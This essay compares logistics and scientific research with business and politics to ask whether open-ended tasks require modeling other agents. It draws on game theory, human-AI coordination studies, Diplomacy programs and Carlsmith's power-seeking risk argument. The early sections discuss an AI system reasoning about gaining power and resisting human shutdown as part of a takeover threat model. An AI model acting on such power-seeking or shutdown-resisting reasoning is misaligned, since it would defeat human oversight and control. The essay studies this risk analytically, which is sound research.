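# Do Open-Ended Tasks Require Modeling Adversaries? Research, Engineering and Logistics Compared with Business and Politics

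## What does it mean for an open-ended task to need strategic modeling?

Strategic modeling means representing other people, firms or machines as agents that choose their actions in response to one's own, and planning accordingly. Poker players and union negotiators do it. People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) care about it because a system that models people well enough to bargain with them may also be able to deceive them. They often argue that any AI system good at open-ended work in the real world will have to understand other people, power and its own position. Some propose that scientific research, engineering design and logistics are exceptions, because they are open-ended but require little of this understanding, while business competition, lobbying and election campaigns require a great deal.

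A medical supplier employs a dispatcher and a sales manager. The dispatcher has to plan next week's deliveries with six vans, about forty stops a day, a driver on leave and roadworks on the main bridge. The sales manager has to win a hospital's contract from the rival that holds it now.

The dispatcher needs to know a fair amount about people, such as how long each clinic takes to unload a van, which clinics have nobody at the door before nine, and how many hours drivers may work. These facts mostly stay the same when the dispatcher plans around them, although a driver who gets the worst route every day will eventually complain or leave. The sales manager's information is less stable, because what the hospital's buyers will accept depends on what the manager offers, and what the rival will bid depends on what the rival expects the manager to bid.

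An open-ended task has no fixed procedure and no complete list of allowed moves, and the worker has to find the intermediate goals. Both jobs are open-ended. Finding short routes for six vans over a fixed list of stops is a closed problem, but the dispatcher's week as a whole is open, because the dispatcher may also hire a seventh van, move a clinic to Thursday, or work out that the real problem is the loading bay. Chess has an opponent but is closed, since the rules fix every legal move. A task can be open-ended without containing an opponent, as the dispatcher's is, and the dispute is about how often real work is like that.

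Strategic awareness covers more than modeling other choosers. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, applies the term to systems that plan using models of the world good enough to represent "the causal upshot of gaining and maintaining different forms of power" over humans and the environment. Such a system could answer, about as well as a human can, what would happen if it had more computing power or if it tried to stop humans from turning it off. Carlsmith treats awareness as a matter of degree. He rules out AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, because it models only the board. He also doubts that self-driving cars have strategic awareness, since as he understands them they combine map-style route planning with short-term predictions of behavior on the road.

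AlphaGo does model another decision-maker, though, because it picks its moves by looking ahead to the opponent's replies. It therefore has strategic modeling without strategic awareness. The two test questions also differ in how much they require a model of people. A research system could work out what more computing power would bring (more simulations, sooner) without modeling people, but predicting the result of resisting shutdown requires some idea of how the humans trying to shut it down would respond. A system might do well on the first question and badly on the second, so anyone assessing a research system should probably score them separately.

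Carlsmith cares about strategic awareness because it is one of three properties in his six-premise argument that AI systems could permanently disempower humanity by 2070. The other two are advanced capability and agentic planning, which means making and carrying out plans toward objectives using a model of the world. He put the chance of disempowerment by 2070 at about 5% in April 2021 and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. The argument relies on systems working out that power would help them reach their objectives. A system whose models do not cover power cannot work that out, so it would be good news if a large class of valuable work needed no strategic awareness.

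### The argument and the proposed exception

Set out in steps, the common argument runs like this:

1. The AI systems that people most want are ones that can carry out open-ended tasks in the real world.
2. To carry out such a task, a system has to set its own intermediate goals and plan toward them using a model of the world.
3. In the real world, other people hold the money, permissions and information that plans depend on, and they react to what the system does. A planner that leaves their reactions out will fail, so a good one models people as choosers.
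4. A model that covers people's choices, the resources they control and the system's own place among them also covers what would follow from gaining or losing power over them.
5. So a system that is good at open-ended tasks is strategically aware.

Defenders of the exception can accept steps 1 and 2, but they reject step 3 for one class of work. A chemist looking for a better catalyst sets intermediate goals for years, abandoning some and inventing others, and her obstacles are chemical. On this view, step 3 relies on an ambiguity, because the real world contains people but the part of it that a given task is about may not. Step 4 looks weaker as a general claim than as a claim about business or politics. AlphaGo is a counterexample to the general claim, but a system that plans a merger already models the people and the resources.

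Carlsmith makes a more guarded case than these five steps, based on incentives. He begins with reasons why an automated economy might do without strategically aware planners. Many tasks, such as translating languages or classifying proteins, do not seem to require them. Specialized systems may need them less, and builders who fear the risks may prefer something else. On the other side, he gives most weight to their usefulness. He argues that planning with a model of the world is a powerful and general way to act in complex, novel settings that allow little trial and error. His examples include running successful scientific experiments as well as selling profitable products and achieving political and military goals. He connects strategic awareness with a basic capacity to understand what is going on, deal with other agents and recognize routes to an objective. Insofar as people want to use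 AI in business, military and political strategy, he expects incentives to build systems that can recognize and use "available levers of real-world power".

He uses science as an example in his case for planning, but the particular incentive he describes for awareness comes from business, war and politics. Defenders of the exception want to make a similar distinction. He does not make it himself, and he thinks awareness would be very useful for all the types of task he lists, including experiments.

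He also warns against trusting this kind of reasoning too far. His impression is that claims of the form "humans do X using Y, so AI systems that do X will need Y" have a poor track record. He notes that one might have expected writing complex code or playing the video game StarCraft to require high-level planning, but in 2021 it was unclear whether the systems that did these things planned at all. One might also have expected driving to require a broad understanding of what is going on, but self-driving cars had little of it. These cases are suggestive at best, since the code and StarCraft systems may have planned. They still count against step 3, which claims that tasks need certain abilities. They help defenders of the exception less than it may seem, because the belief that a chemist can ignore other people also comes from watching humans do chemistry.

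### Obstacles that scheme and obstacles that do not

The idea behind the exception is older than the field of AI safety. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who coined the word "cybernetics" for the study of control and communication, asked what sort of enemy a scientist faces and described two devils. The Manichaean devil, named after an ancient religion in which evil is a power at war with good, is an opponent who means to win. He bluffs, keeps his policy secret, and changes it as soon as someone begins to work it out. The Augustinian devil is named after the theologian who held that evil is only the absence of good, and Wiener calls him the measure of our own weakness. Uncovering him may take all our resources, but once we have done so, he does not change his policy to confuse us again.

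Wiener likens nature to the Augustinian devil because it is hard to decode but doesn't invent new ways to jam the signal. He cites Einstein's remark that "The Lord is subtle, but he isn't simply mean", and adds that a scientist who looks for a force trying to confuse him is wasting his time.

Wiener concluded from this that mistakes matter less in research than in chess. A physicist has plenty of time for his experiments, and nature won't discover his methods and exploit a bad one. His results therefore depend on his best moments, while a chess player's depend on his worst, because an alert opponent will punish a single slip. Wiener had done effective work in science himself, though carelessness kept spoiling his chess. This is only one person's experience, and being careless is different from being unable to model an opponent. More relevant here, he also thought scientists have to regard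 their opponent as an honorable enemy to be effective, and that this habit makes them easy for unprincipled people to fool in war and politics. If he was right, people can be good at research but bad at handling schemers, and the habits that help them in research may even make them worse at it.

Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens*, a study of rationality, draws a related distinction between parametric and strategic settings. A parametric reasoner treats the surroundings as given, while a strategic reasoner takes into account other choosers who are also taking the reasoner into account. In a discussion of evolution, Elster adds a case that Wiener's devils leave out, an environment that changes for outside reasons, as climate and geology do, without reacting to the creatures that live in it. The dispatcher's weather is of this sort, so it is not strategic even though it changes a great deal.

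Elster also calls an organism's situation among other evolving organisms "quasi-strategic", because he believes that only humans are capable of truly strategic behavior. Some research involves this in-between case. Bacteria evolve resistance to a drug once doctors use it widely, so a drug designer's obstacle responds to her work without choosing to. A task is against nature if its obstacles do not choose their behavior in response to the worker. By this definition, overcoming drug resistance is a task against nature, though a borderline one.

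The same act can have both parametric and strategic reasons. *Game Theory*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of Shakespeare's Henry V, who has his French prisoners killed during the Battle of Agincourt. Henry's stated reason, that the prisoners might free themselves and threaten his position, is parametric. A game theorist could add a strategic reason. Henry's own soldiers see the killing and see that the enemy has seen it, so they know what the enemy will do to them if they lose.

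Research on game-playing AI has a formal version of the distinction. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2022) defines a Markov game, a general model of several players acting over time. In each state s, the players simultaneously choose actions a₁, …, aₙ. A function f(s, a₁, …, aₙ) gives the next state, and a function rᵢ(s, a₁, …, aₙ) gives player i's reward. Each player wants a policy, a rule for choosing actions in each state, that maximizes expected reward given the other players' policies. A task against nature is a game with only one player. The other players' actions drop out, the reward becomes r(s, a), and the game reduces to a Markov decision process, in which one agent interacts with a fixed environment.

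Adding a second player does not always change the problem. Suppose that in each tender the sales manager can bid high or low. A high bid earns 100 if the rival also bids high and nothing if the rival bids low, and a low bid earns 40 either way. Past tenders show the rival bidding low 30% of the time. If the manager treats that as a fixed fact, the rival averages out:

r̄(s, a) = Σ_b q(b | s) · r(s, a, b)

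Here b is the rival's action and q(b | s) is the probability of that action in state s. The high bid is worth 0.7 × 100 = 70 and the low bid is worth 40, so the manager should bid high. The rival's action no longer appears on the left-hand side, so the problem has become a one-player game.

So the manager bids high on every tender. The rival notices and starts bidding low every time, and the high bid now earns nothing. The 30% estimate was accurate until the manager relied on it. The manager needed q(b | s, π), a probability that also depends on the manager's own policy π. A 30% chance of rain on Wednesday needs no such correction, because the dispatcher's routes do not affect the rain.

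### Four grades of modeling

There are several steps between ignoring people and planning to sway them, and numbering these steps is useful. The scale here is for convenience and is not an established measure.

| Grade | How other agents appear in the worker's model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | They do not appear | Choosing an alloy for a bracket from its load, weight and cost |
| 1 | As fixed statistics | Estimating how many clinics will have someone at the door before nine |
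| 2 | As agents who respond to one's actions | Setting a delivery fee, knowing that some customers will order less often |
| 3 | As agents whom one plans to influence | Choosing which colleagues of a legislator to approach first, so that she changes her vote |

In the tender example, q(b | s) is grade 1 and q(b | s, π) is grade 2. Grade 3 uses the same mathematics as grade 2 for a different purpose. Someone setting a delivery fee predicts how customers will respond and accepts that response, while a lobbyist predicts how a legislator will respond and acts in order to get that response. Both use a model of how other people's behavior depends on their own actions. This suggests that the step from grade 1 to grade 2 is larger than the step from grade 2 to grade 3. A system that can predict responses well already has most of what it would need to plan how to bring them about, so a task that needs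 only grade 2 is less reassuring than its grade suggests.

The grades describe how a model represents people, but not how much of the world it covers. AlphaGo models its opponent at grade 2, though its model covers only the game on a 361-point board. Strategic awareness in Carlsmith's sense requires something like grade 2 modeling of people across the real world, in a model that also includes the system itself.

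### Nature, partners and rivals

Cooperative tasks need strategic modeling, just as competitive ones do. Partners in a cooperative task want the same result, but they have to fit their actions to each other's to succeed. Two people carrying a sofa down a staircase have no conflict of interest, but they can still get it stuck if they don't anticipate each other's movements.

Bakhtin and colleagues explain why this is hard for AI systems in particular. Many successful game-playing systems learned by self-play, playing against or alongside copies of themselves. In two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss, self-play can in principle reach a strategy that does not lose on average against anyone. There is no such guarantee for cooperation with humans, even with infinite computing power and memory, because a complex task may allow arbitrarily many conventions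 for working together and humans use only a few of them. For example, a system trained from scratch by self-play in a cooperative game with free communication would almost certainly not arrive at English, because nothing in the game's structure favors English over other possible languages. It would do badly with an English-speaking partner however well it worked with its copies. To cooperate well with people, the system has to learn from humans or about them.

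There are therefore three kinds of task to compare: tasks against nature, tasks with partners and tasks against rivals. Most jobs combine them. The dispatcher works mainly against nature, dealing with distances, hours and traffic, but also works with the drivers as partners. The sales manager's contest with the rival over the contract is nearly zero-sum. The manager's dealings with the hospital are mixed-motive, meaning that the two sides' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Both want a deal, but they disagree about the price. Most business and politics is mixed-motive. So the claim that logistics needs little strategic modeling means that most of the work is against nature and that someone else can handle the part involving people.

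### What a task demands and what a system knows

A task demands a grade of modeling if no worker could do it well with less. One would test this by taking the modeling away and seeing whether the work gets worse. A system has a grade of modeling if it gained that ability in training, whether or not any task called for it, so one would have to test the system itself.

Whether a task needs strategic modeling depends on how well it has to be done. When Carlsmith lists tasks that seem to need no strategic awareness, he adds "at least at current levels of performance", and he leaves open what methods would emerge if developers pushed performance to its limit. A dispatcher who needs only an adequate plan can treat drivers as fixed statistics, but one who wants the best plan over a year has to account for how drivers will respond to it.

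Whether a task needs strategic modeling also depends on where one draws the task's boundaries. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's long-term planning with several separate systems. One predicts how a plan would affect the company's earnings, another generates plans that score well on that prediction, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the chosen plan into sub-tasks. None of these systems needs to be strategically aware, but together they plan toward earnings with strategic awareness because somebody designed the combination to do so. Humans could fill some of these roles as a check, though Carlsmith expects pressure to replace them as the systems get faster. Similarly, an engineering system that hands every negotiation to a person might stay at grade 0 while the project around it reaches grade 3.

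A system may know much more than its tasks require. Carlsmith remarks that training on large collections of internet text seems ill-suited to limiting a system's understanding of its strategic situation. If research, design and logistics did not require strategic awareness, people would have less incentive to build strategically aware systems for that work. Carlsmith says he would take substantial comfort if such systems were not uniquely useful for some of the work people want from AI. But a system could still have acquired strategic awareness from its training text.

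## Does competition require more modeling of others than cooperation does?

Each morning the dispatcher has one urgent delivery to send to the clinic by one of two roads. Each day exactly one of the roads has trouble. A van that avoids the trouble always arrives on time. A van that runs into it arrives on time with probability 0.2 on road A and 0.4 on road B. The probability is higher on B because it has more side streets.

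Suppose first that the trouble is a storm, which hits A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.7. The dispatcher works out how often each road succeeds:

Always A: 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.76

Always B: 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.58

So the van should take A every day.

Now suppose that the trouble is a thief, who waits on one road each morning. He has watched the vans for weeks and knows the dispatcher's habits, though not today's choice. If the van always takes A, he waits on A, and success falls from 76% to 20%. Always taking B yields 40%. The dispatcher can do better than either by being unpredictable. Let p be the probability that the van takes A:

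Thief on A: 0.2p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 − 0.8p

Thief on B: 1 × p + 0.4 × (1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.6p

The first figure falls as p rises and the second increases, so the lower of the two is highest where they are equal. Setting them equal gives 0.6 = 1.4p, so p = 3/7 and both figures are 23/35, about 66%.

A dispatcher who puts three A marbles and four B marbles in a bag, and draws one each morning, will therefore succeed about 66% of the time whatever the thief does. The dispatcher needs the rules (one thief, two roads) and the payoffs (0.2, 0.4 and 1) to work this out, but doesn't need to know whether the thief is clever, lazy or new to the job, or even whether he wants to stop the van. The storm plan requires more information about the obstacle, because it is right only if the 0.3 is right.

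This is still grade 2 modeling on the four-grade scale, because the dispatcher plans for someone who responds. But the dispatcher works out that response from the payoff table, without using a human model (a learned representation of what people want, believe, approve or do).

### Why self-play works against a single rival

The thief can do the same calculation from his side. If he waits on A with probability 3/7, the van gets through 23/35 of the time on either road, so the dispatcher cannot beat 66% against a thief who plays well. The most that one side can guarantee equals the least to which the other side can hold it. John von Neumann, one of the founders of game theory, proved in 1928 that this is true of every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of strategies. If M is the table of payoffs to the first player, and x and y are the probabilities with which the two players mix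 their options, then

max_x min_y xᵀMy = min_y max_x xᵀMy = v

This is the minimax theorem, and v is the value of the game (23/35 for the dispatcher).

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. The theorem implies that in a two-player game of this kind, any equilibrium strategy also secures the value of the game against any opponent (MacQueen and Wright, 2023, *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*). This matters for AI because a learner only has to find an equilibrium, and it can look for one by playing against itself.

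A program can play both the dispatcher and the thief and keep improving at each role. If its dispatcher favors A too much, its thief learns to wait on A, which pushes the dispatcher back toward B. With a suitable learning rule, the average of these choices approaches the 3/7 mixture without the program ever needing to face a human thief. In chess and Go, self-play teaches a program to avoid lines of play that a good opponent would punish. In two-player poker, it also teaches the program how often to bluff.

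A program that has trained against copies of itself in a zero-sum game shouldn't do worse when it first plays against people, though they play differently. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains that an opponent's mistakes can only help a player who has planned for the worst. In the paper's example, the program avoids one branch because it plans for a good reply there, and takes another that should earn it 3 points. The human then makes a mistake and the program gets 7.

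They contrast this with a game in which both players receive the same payoff. The program takes the branch worth 8 on the assumption that its partner will choose well. The partner makes a mistake, and both players get 1, the worst outcome in the game.

### Partners have conventions

Planning for the worst is not much use with a partner. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) show this with a simple game in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Two strangers each pull one of ten identical levers, and each gets 1 point if they pull the same one. Pulling a lever at random gives a 10% chance of a match, whatever the stranger does. Like the dispatcher's 66%, this figure is guaranteed, but it is far below the 100% that a pair could get by agreeing on a lever in advance.

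In a second version, one lever pays only 0.9 points. A program trained by self-play settles on one of the 1-point levers with its copy and scores perfectly. Another program, trained separately, will probably settle on a different 1-point lever, so the two usually score nothing when paired. They would do better with the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that two separately trained programs can both single out. Self-play will not find that solution, because a program and its copy score more by settling on a 1-point lever.

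Human strangers often share a background that helps them coordinate, which a self-play program lacks. Hu and colleagues mention the economist Thomas Schelling's question of where to meet a friend you have lost in New York City. People can answer it because their shared background makes some places stand out.

Hanabi, a cooperative card game, became the standard test. Players can see everyone's cards except their own, and they can give each other only a few hints, such as pointing out all the blue cards in a hand. Together they try to play the cards in order, for a maximum of 25 points. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed the game as a benchmark, reported that learning programs from separate training runs scored only slightly above zero when they played together.

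Hu and colleagues measured the same gap with a stronger program. It averaged 23.97 points with its training partner but 2.52 with versions of itself from other training runs, because the versions had developed incompatible codes. For example, one version hinted at the fifth color to mean "discard your first card", but its partner interpreted the hint as "play your second card".

Their remedy, other-play, trains the program with a copy of itself for which the colors have been randomly swapped, so a private meaning for "blue" is useless. Ordinary self-play seeks the pair of strategies that maximizes the expected score, J(π¹, π²). Other-play maximizes the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)) over all relabelings φ, such as color swaps, that leave the game unchanged. Scores with separately trained partners rose from 2.52 to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the program also had to learn to predict which of its cards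 were playable.

Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 people from a board game club. When paired with the strongest self-play program of the time, the recruits averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85% of games. With the other-play program, they averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45% of games. The other-play program did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on 2 and did worse on 3.

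This result suggests that cooperating with people doesn't always require data about them, since other-play used none. It improved cooperation by removing arbitrary codes, which is easier than learning the codes that humans use. There was still room for improvement, though the comparisons are loose. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) gives an average score of 17 for pairs of humans on an online Hanabi site and 15 for the best hand-written program, which used an explicit model of the human player's thinking. Different people produced each figure, and 20 club members is a small sample.

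### Learning how cooks behave

Carroll and colleagues directly tested how useful a model of human players is. They built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen, put onions in pots and deliver soup. They recorded about 16 games between humans for each of five kitchens and trained a small network to imitate the players. They then trained a program with this network as its partner. For comparison, they trained other programs by self-play or in a population of programs.

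The self-play programs did much worse with a second imitation network, which stood in for a human partner, than they had with themselves. The program that had trained with a human model did much better than they did. When the researchers then paired the programs with 60 people recruited online, the program trained with a human model beat the others in three kitchens and roughly matched the best of them in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation, probably because real people noticed the self-play programs' odd habits and worked around them.

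In one kitchen with two pots, the self-play program used only the top pot and waited there for a soup while its human partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it moved as if everyone would walk in one direction and kept bumping into people until they gave way.

Carroll and colleagues used grade 1 modeling: their program treated the imitated cook as part of the kitchen, with habits that did not change when the program changed its strategy. This model was wrong, since real cooks adapt to their partners, and the program could not take advantage of that. It still did better than a program with no human model. So cooperation may need knowledge of people that zero-sum play does not, without needing the higher grades of modeling.

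Carroll and colleagues also considered whether the program improved only because imitated humans behave erratically, which exposed it to a wider variety of situations. They thought this unlikely, because their population-trained programs should also have been robust but did no better than programs trained through self-play. But they conceded that a program trained on many different kitchens might learn general habits of coordination without any human data.

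More recent work supports that possibility. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained a program with partners that followed deliberately different conventions. In the ring-shaped kitchen, it was the only program to beat the average score that people reached with an expert human partner, although the margin was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). The convention found by plain self-play performed well in only half of the situations where conventions made a difference. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varied the kitchens as well as the partners, and its training partners were products of self-play. Its method coordinated better than earlier ones with unfamiliar programs and simulated humans. The researchers also tested it with 73 people, who each played with six programs, and again report better coordination.

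Training with varied partners has a limit, because a partner may want something the score doesn't capture. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a player who dislikes onions and makes tomato soup, although it takes many extra moves. A program trained with a range of partners who all maximize the score has only played with onion cooks, so it spoils the tomato soup. To help this person, a program needs to represent what people want as well as what they do.

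Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, found something similar in Hanabi with 241 participants. A team's score only weakly predicted whether the person liked the AI partner. A program's score with copies of itself, or with separately trained versions, was a weak-to-moderate predictor. Preferences were more closely related to other things, including how varied the program's actions were and whether it avoided moves that looked irrational, such as discarding a card it had enough information to identify as playable. The study left out programs that imitate humans because their developers had not released them, so it does not show how people would have rated them.

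### Diplomacy

Hanabi and Overcooked are purely cooperative, while the board game Diplomacy mixes cooperation and rivalry. Seven powers fight over 34 supply centers on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them simultaneously. A unit can support another power's attack, but only if its order matches the attack exactly. In the "no-press" version, players may not exchange messages, so they signal through their moves. The game is zero-sum because only one player can win outright, but players can hardly win without allies. The minimax theorem does not apply because there are more than two players.

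In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a network called DipNet to imitate the players in more than 150,000 human games, then let a copy improve by self-play. When the imitating network supported another power, the support was effective 10.2% of the time, meaning that the attack or defense would have failed without it. After self-play, the figure was 5.3%, even though the network supported other powers more often (9.1% of its support orders, up from 7.4%). Self-play had not made it a weaker player, since a lone self-play network among six imitators won 14% of games, while a lone imitator among six self-play networks won 6%. Self-play had eroded a skill that the network had learned from people, and the loss did not show in its win rate.

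Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, separated two possible reasons that Diplomacy is difficult, its enormous number of possible moves and its number of players. Their program, DORA, learned entirely by self-play. They first tested it on a two-player version, France against Austria, which keeps the full map and nearly all the rules. The minimax theorem applies to this version. DORA played 26 games against top human players and averaged 78% of the points after a correction for luck. It won all 13 games it played as Austria.

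They then trained DORA on the seven-player game, in which equal players would average 1/7, or 14.3%. One DORA among six copies of SearchBot, an earlier program built on human games, averaged 11%, while one SearchBot among six DORAs averaged 1.1%. DORA had learned to play very well among copies of itself. When the researchers trained a second DORA from a different random starting point, each version averaged only 3% to 8% among six copies of the other. As with the levers, each training run had found a set of conventions that worked, but the two sets did not match.

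The obvious repair is to start from human play and improve it by self-play. This helped, but Bakhtin and colleagues found in their 2022 work, which the first section drew on for its definition of a Markov game, that such a program drifts away from human habits as training goes on. Their program Diplodocus counteracts the drift with a penalty. It starts from τ, a policy that imitates humans, and each player i chooses a policy πᵢ to maximize

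uᵢ(π) − λ · D_KL(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

The first term is the expected reward. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they are identical. The number λ sets the size of the penalty for departing from human habits.

The resulting policy is roughly proportional to τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the average reward from action a. Suppose humans choose move X 90% of the time and move Y 10% of the time, and Y is worth 0.1 more. With λ = 1, the program chooses Y about 11% of the time, much as humans do. With λ = 0.1 it chooses Y 23% of the time, and with λ = 0.01 almost always. But a move that humans never make keeps a probability of zero however good it looks, and a very rare move has to be much better than the alternatives before the program chooses it often.

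Diplodocus uses different values of λ for itself and for others. While planning, it models the other players as a mixture ranging from nearly reward-maximizing to strongly human-like. For its own moves it uses a low λ for most of the game, so it plays close to the best response to that mixture.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested this in a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, with one program and six people in each game. Two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26% of the points and ranked first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd. Another program, which learned the best response to imitated humans, averaged 23% and ranked sixth. The researchers caution that the error margins, about four percentage points for each program, are too wide to show that Diplodocus beats the best humans. The margins also make its lead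 over the best-response program uncertain. DORA's low rank is harder to dismiss because it fits the earlier experiments. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which program was which, and each named a version of Diplodocus as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

Paquette and colleagues found that 7.7% of people's support for other powers was effective in games without messages, compared with 23.6% in games with private messages. CICERO, which Meta's AI researchers described in *Science* in 2022, plays the version with private messages. It combines a language model with a planner related to the one in Diplodocus. The planner uses the board and the conversation to predict what each player is likely to do. CICERO then picks a move for itself and one for its correspondent to make, and writes a message consistent with both. It scored well above the human average in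 an anonymous online league. The planner in Diplodocus works at grade 2, predicting players and responding to them. CICERO works at grade 3, because its messages are meant to change what other players do. Both rely on records of human play, not the rules alone, to model how people cooperate.

### Language models

Unlike DORA, a general-purpose language model starts out knowing human conventions, because it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing. This knowledge should help it work with partners, but there is no guarantee that the model will use it.

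Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 and other models play simple two-player games repeatedly. The models did well in games like the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other. They did worse in the Battle of the Sexes, a mixed-motive game in which two players want to end up at the same event but prefer different ones. A fair solution is to take turns, but GPT-4 did not alternate when its partner did. It coordinated better when the researchers asked it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own, so it apparently had the relevant knowledge but needed a prompt to apply it.

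GPT-4 dates from 2023, and later models may well alternate without prompting, so the result is better evidence about how rivalry differs from partnership than about the limits of current systems. GPT-4 did worse in the game where the best choice depended on predicting the other player's move, and it improved when prompted to make that prediction.

### Where the guarantee runs out

The evidence so far suggests that competition in two-player zero-sum games with known rules requires less modeling of particular people than cooperation does. This conclusion weakens quickly for other kinds of competition.

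Even inside them, a player can win more than the guarantee. Suppose the thief is lazy and waits on road A nine mornings out of ten because it is near his house. The dispatcher who draws marbles still succeeds 66% of the time, because the mixture makes the thief's choice irrelevant. A dispatcher who has noticed the habit can always take B and succeed 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 94% of the time. The extra 28 points come entirely from modeling this thief. Relying on that model is risky, because if the thief catches on and moves to B, success falls to 40%.

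The same is true of programs. Bakhtin and colleagues trained other programs solely to beat the two-player DORA, which they held fixed. The best of these won 90.5% of its games against DORA, which had beaten top humans. When DORA was allowed to search for better moves during play, this fell only to 85.8%. In a game with an astronomical number of moves, DORA had only approximated an equilibrium, so the guarantee held only approximately, and an opponent with an accurate model of DORA could exploit its remaining weaknesses.

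Self-play produced a program that beat professional players at six-player poker, even though the theorem does not cover games with six players. MacQueen and Wright offer an explanation. Some games with many players can be broken down into separate two-player contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If equilibrium play in the whole game is also close to equilibrium play in each contest, self-play produces strategies that hold up against opponents it did not train with. Their experiments with Leduc poker, a small version of the game, suggest that self-play settles on strategies that approximately meet both conditions.

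They also show how the guarantee fails without the second condition. In their game Offense-Defense, players 1 and 2 can each attack the other or attack player 0, who can either defend or relax. If players 1 and 2 attack each other while player 0 relaxes, the game is in equilibrium, because nobody gains by changing strategy alone. But if both attack player 0 instead, player 0 loses twice the usual penalty. Relaxing is therefore safe only as long as the other two stay enemies, and to predict whether they will, player 0 needs to know something about them. Ganging up is a large part of Diplomacy but a much smaller part of poker, which is probably why self-play handled poker better.

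The sales manager's contest for the hospital contract is further from the theorem than any of these games. The rival can bid lower, but it can also poach an engineer, offer a service nobody had thought of, or persuade the hospital to change its specifications, so the manager cannot list every possible move and solve the game. A third firm may enter. The two firms are not strict opponents either, since both would earn more if prices stayed high, whether people or algorithms set them. The manager also has to understand the hospital, as a customer, to find a deal that both sides want. The manager cannot compute a safe mixture of bids in advance, as the dispatcher could for the two roads, and has to learn how these particular people and firms behave.

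## Can scientific research be done without modeling other people?

A chemist wants a catalyst that makes ammonia at a lower temperature. Nothing in her reactor responds to her plans, so her problem looks like the opposite of the sales manager's. But before she starts she has to decide that this catalyst is worth two years of her time, and afterwards she has to persuade a journal, a grant panel and the engineers who might use it. On the four-grade scale, her project looks roughly like this:

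| Stage | Grade | What she has to know about other people |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | 1, or 2 in a crowded field | What others have already found, what they would find useful, and whether a rival will change plans on hearing of hers |
| Forming hypotheses | 0 | Nothing, since a guess about a metal surface is right or wrong whoever makes it |
| Designing and running experiments | 0 | Nothing, unless the experiment is on people |
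| Checking | 0 with a mechanical checker, otherwise 1 or 2 | What evidence her colleagues accept and what they will doubt |
| Writing up | 2 | How readers will respond to the way she puts the argument |
| Winning funding and credit | 3 | What would make a panel pay, and how to stay ahead of rival groups |

Experiments on people require more modeling, because patients who know they have taken a new drug often feel better for that reason alone, and volunteers in a psychology study may give the answer they think the experimenter wants. Medicine's standard solution is the double-blind trial, in which neither the patients nor their doctors know who got the drug. Expectations then affect both groups about equally and cancel out when the groups are compared, which turns a grade 2 problem into something close to a grade 1 problem.

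### Choosing a question

A problem is open if nobody has published a solution, so whether it is open depends on what other people have done. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed. Avoiding this mistake takes only grade 1 knowledge, because the chemist can search the literature and old papers do not change in response to her search.

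Whether a problem is interesting also depends on people. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a benchmark of 68 conjectures that Bloom picked from the 652 open problems on his site. A problem qualified only if its solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal had a human produced it, and would interest many people in the field. They call this a personal and subjective judgment. Bloom had objected to earlier uses of his list as a measure of AI progress, partly because many of the problems AI systems had solved were obscure and solvable with small changes to well-known techniques.

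The benchmark therefore leaves the choice of problem to a human, as Adamczewski and Bloom say. They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much harder than proving them. Only some of this difficulty concerns other people. A lemma is a smaller result on the way to a theorem, and it is good if it helps to prove the theorem, whatever anyone thinks of it. But Litt also describes his research as looking for the most basic situation "in which our understanding fails", and a researcher needs to know what other mathematicians understand to find that.

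### Problems that supply their own score

AlphaFold is the best-known example of an AI system that did scientific work without modeling people. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, and finding one shape in the laboratory can take months or years. In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP, a competition to predict structures that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. AlphaFold 2 finished far ahead of the other entrants, and its typical prediction was about as accurate as a laboratory measurement. Two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

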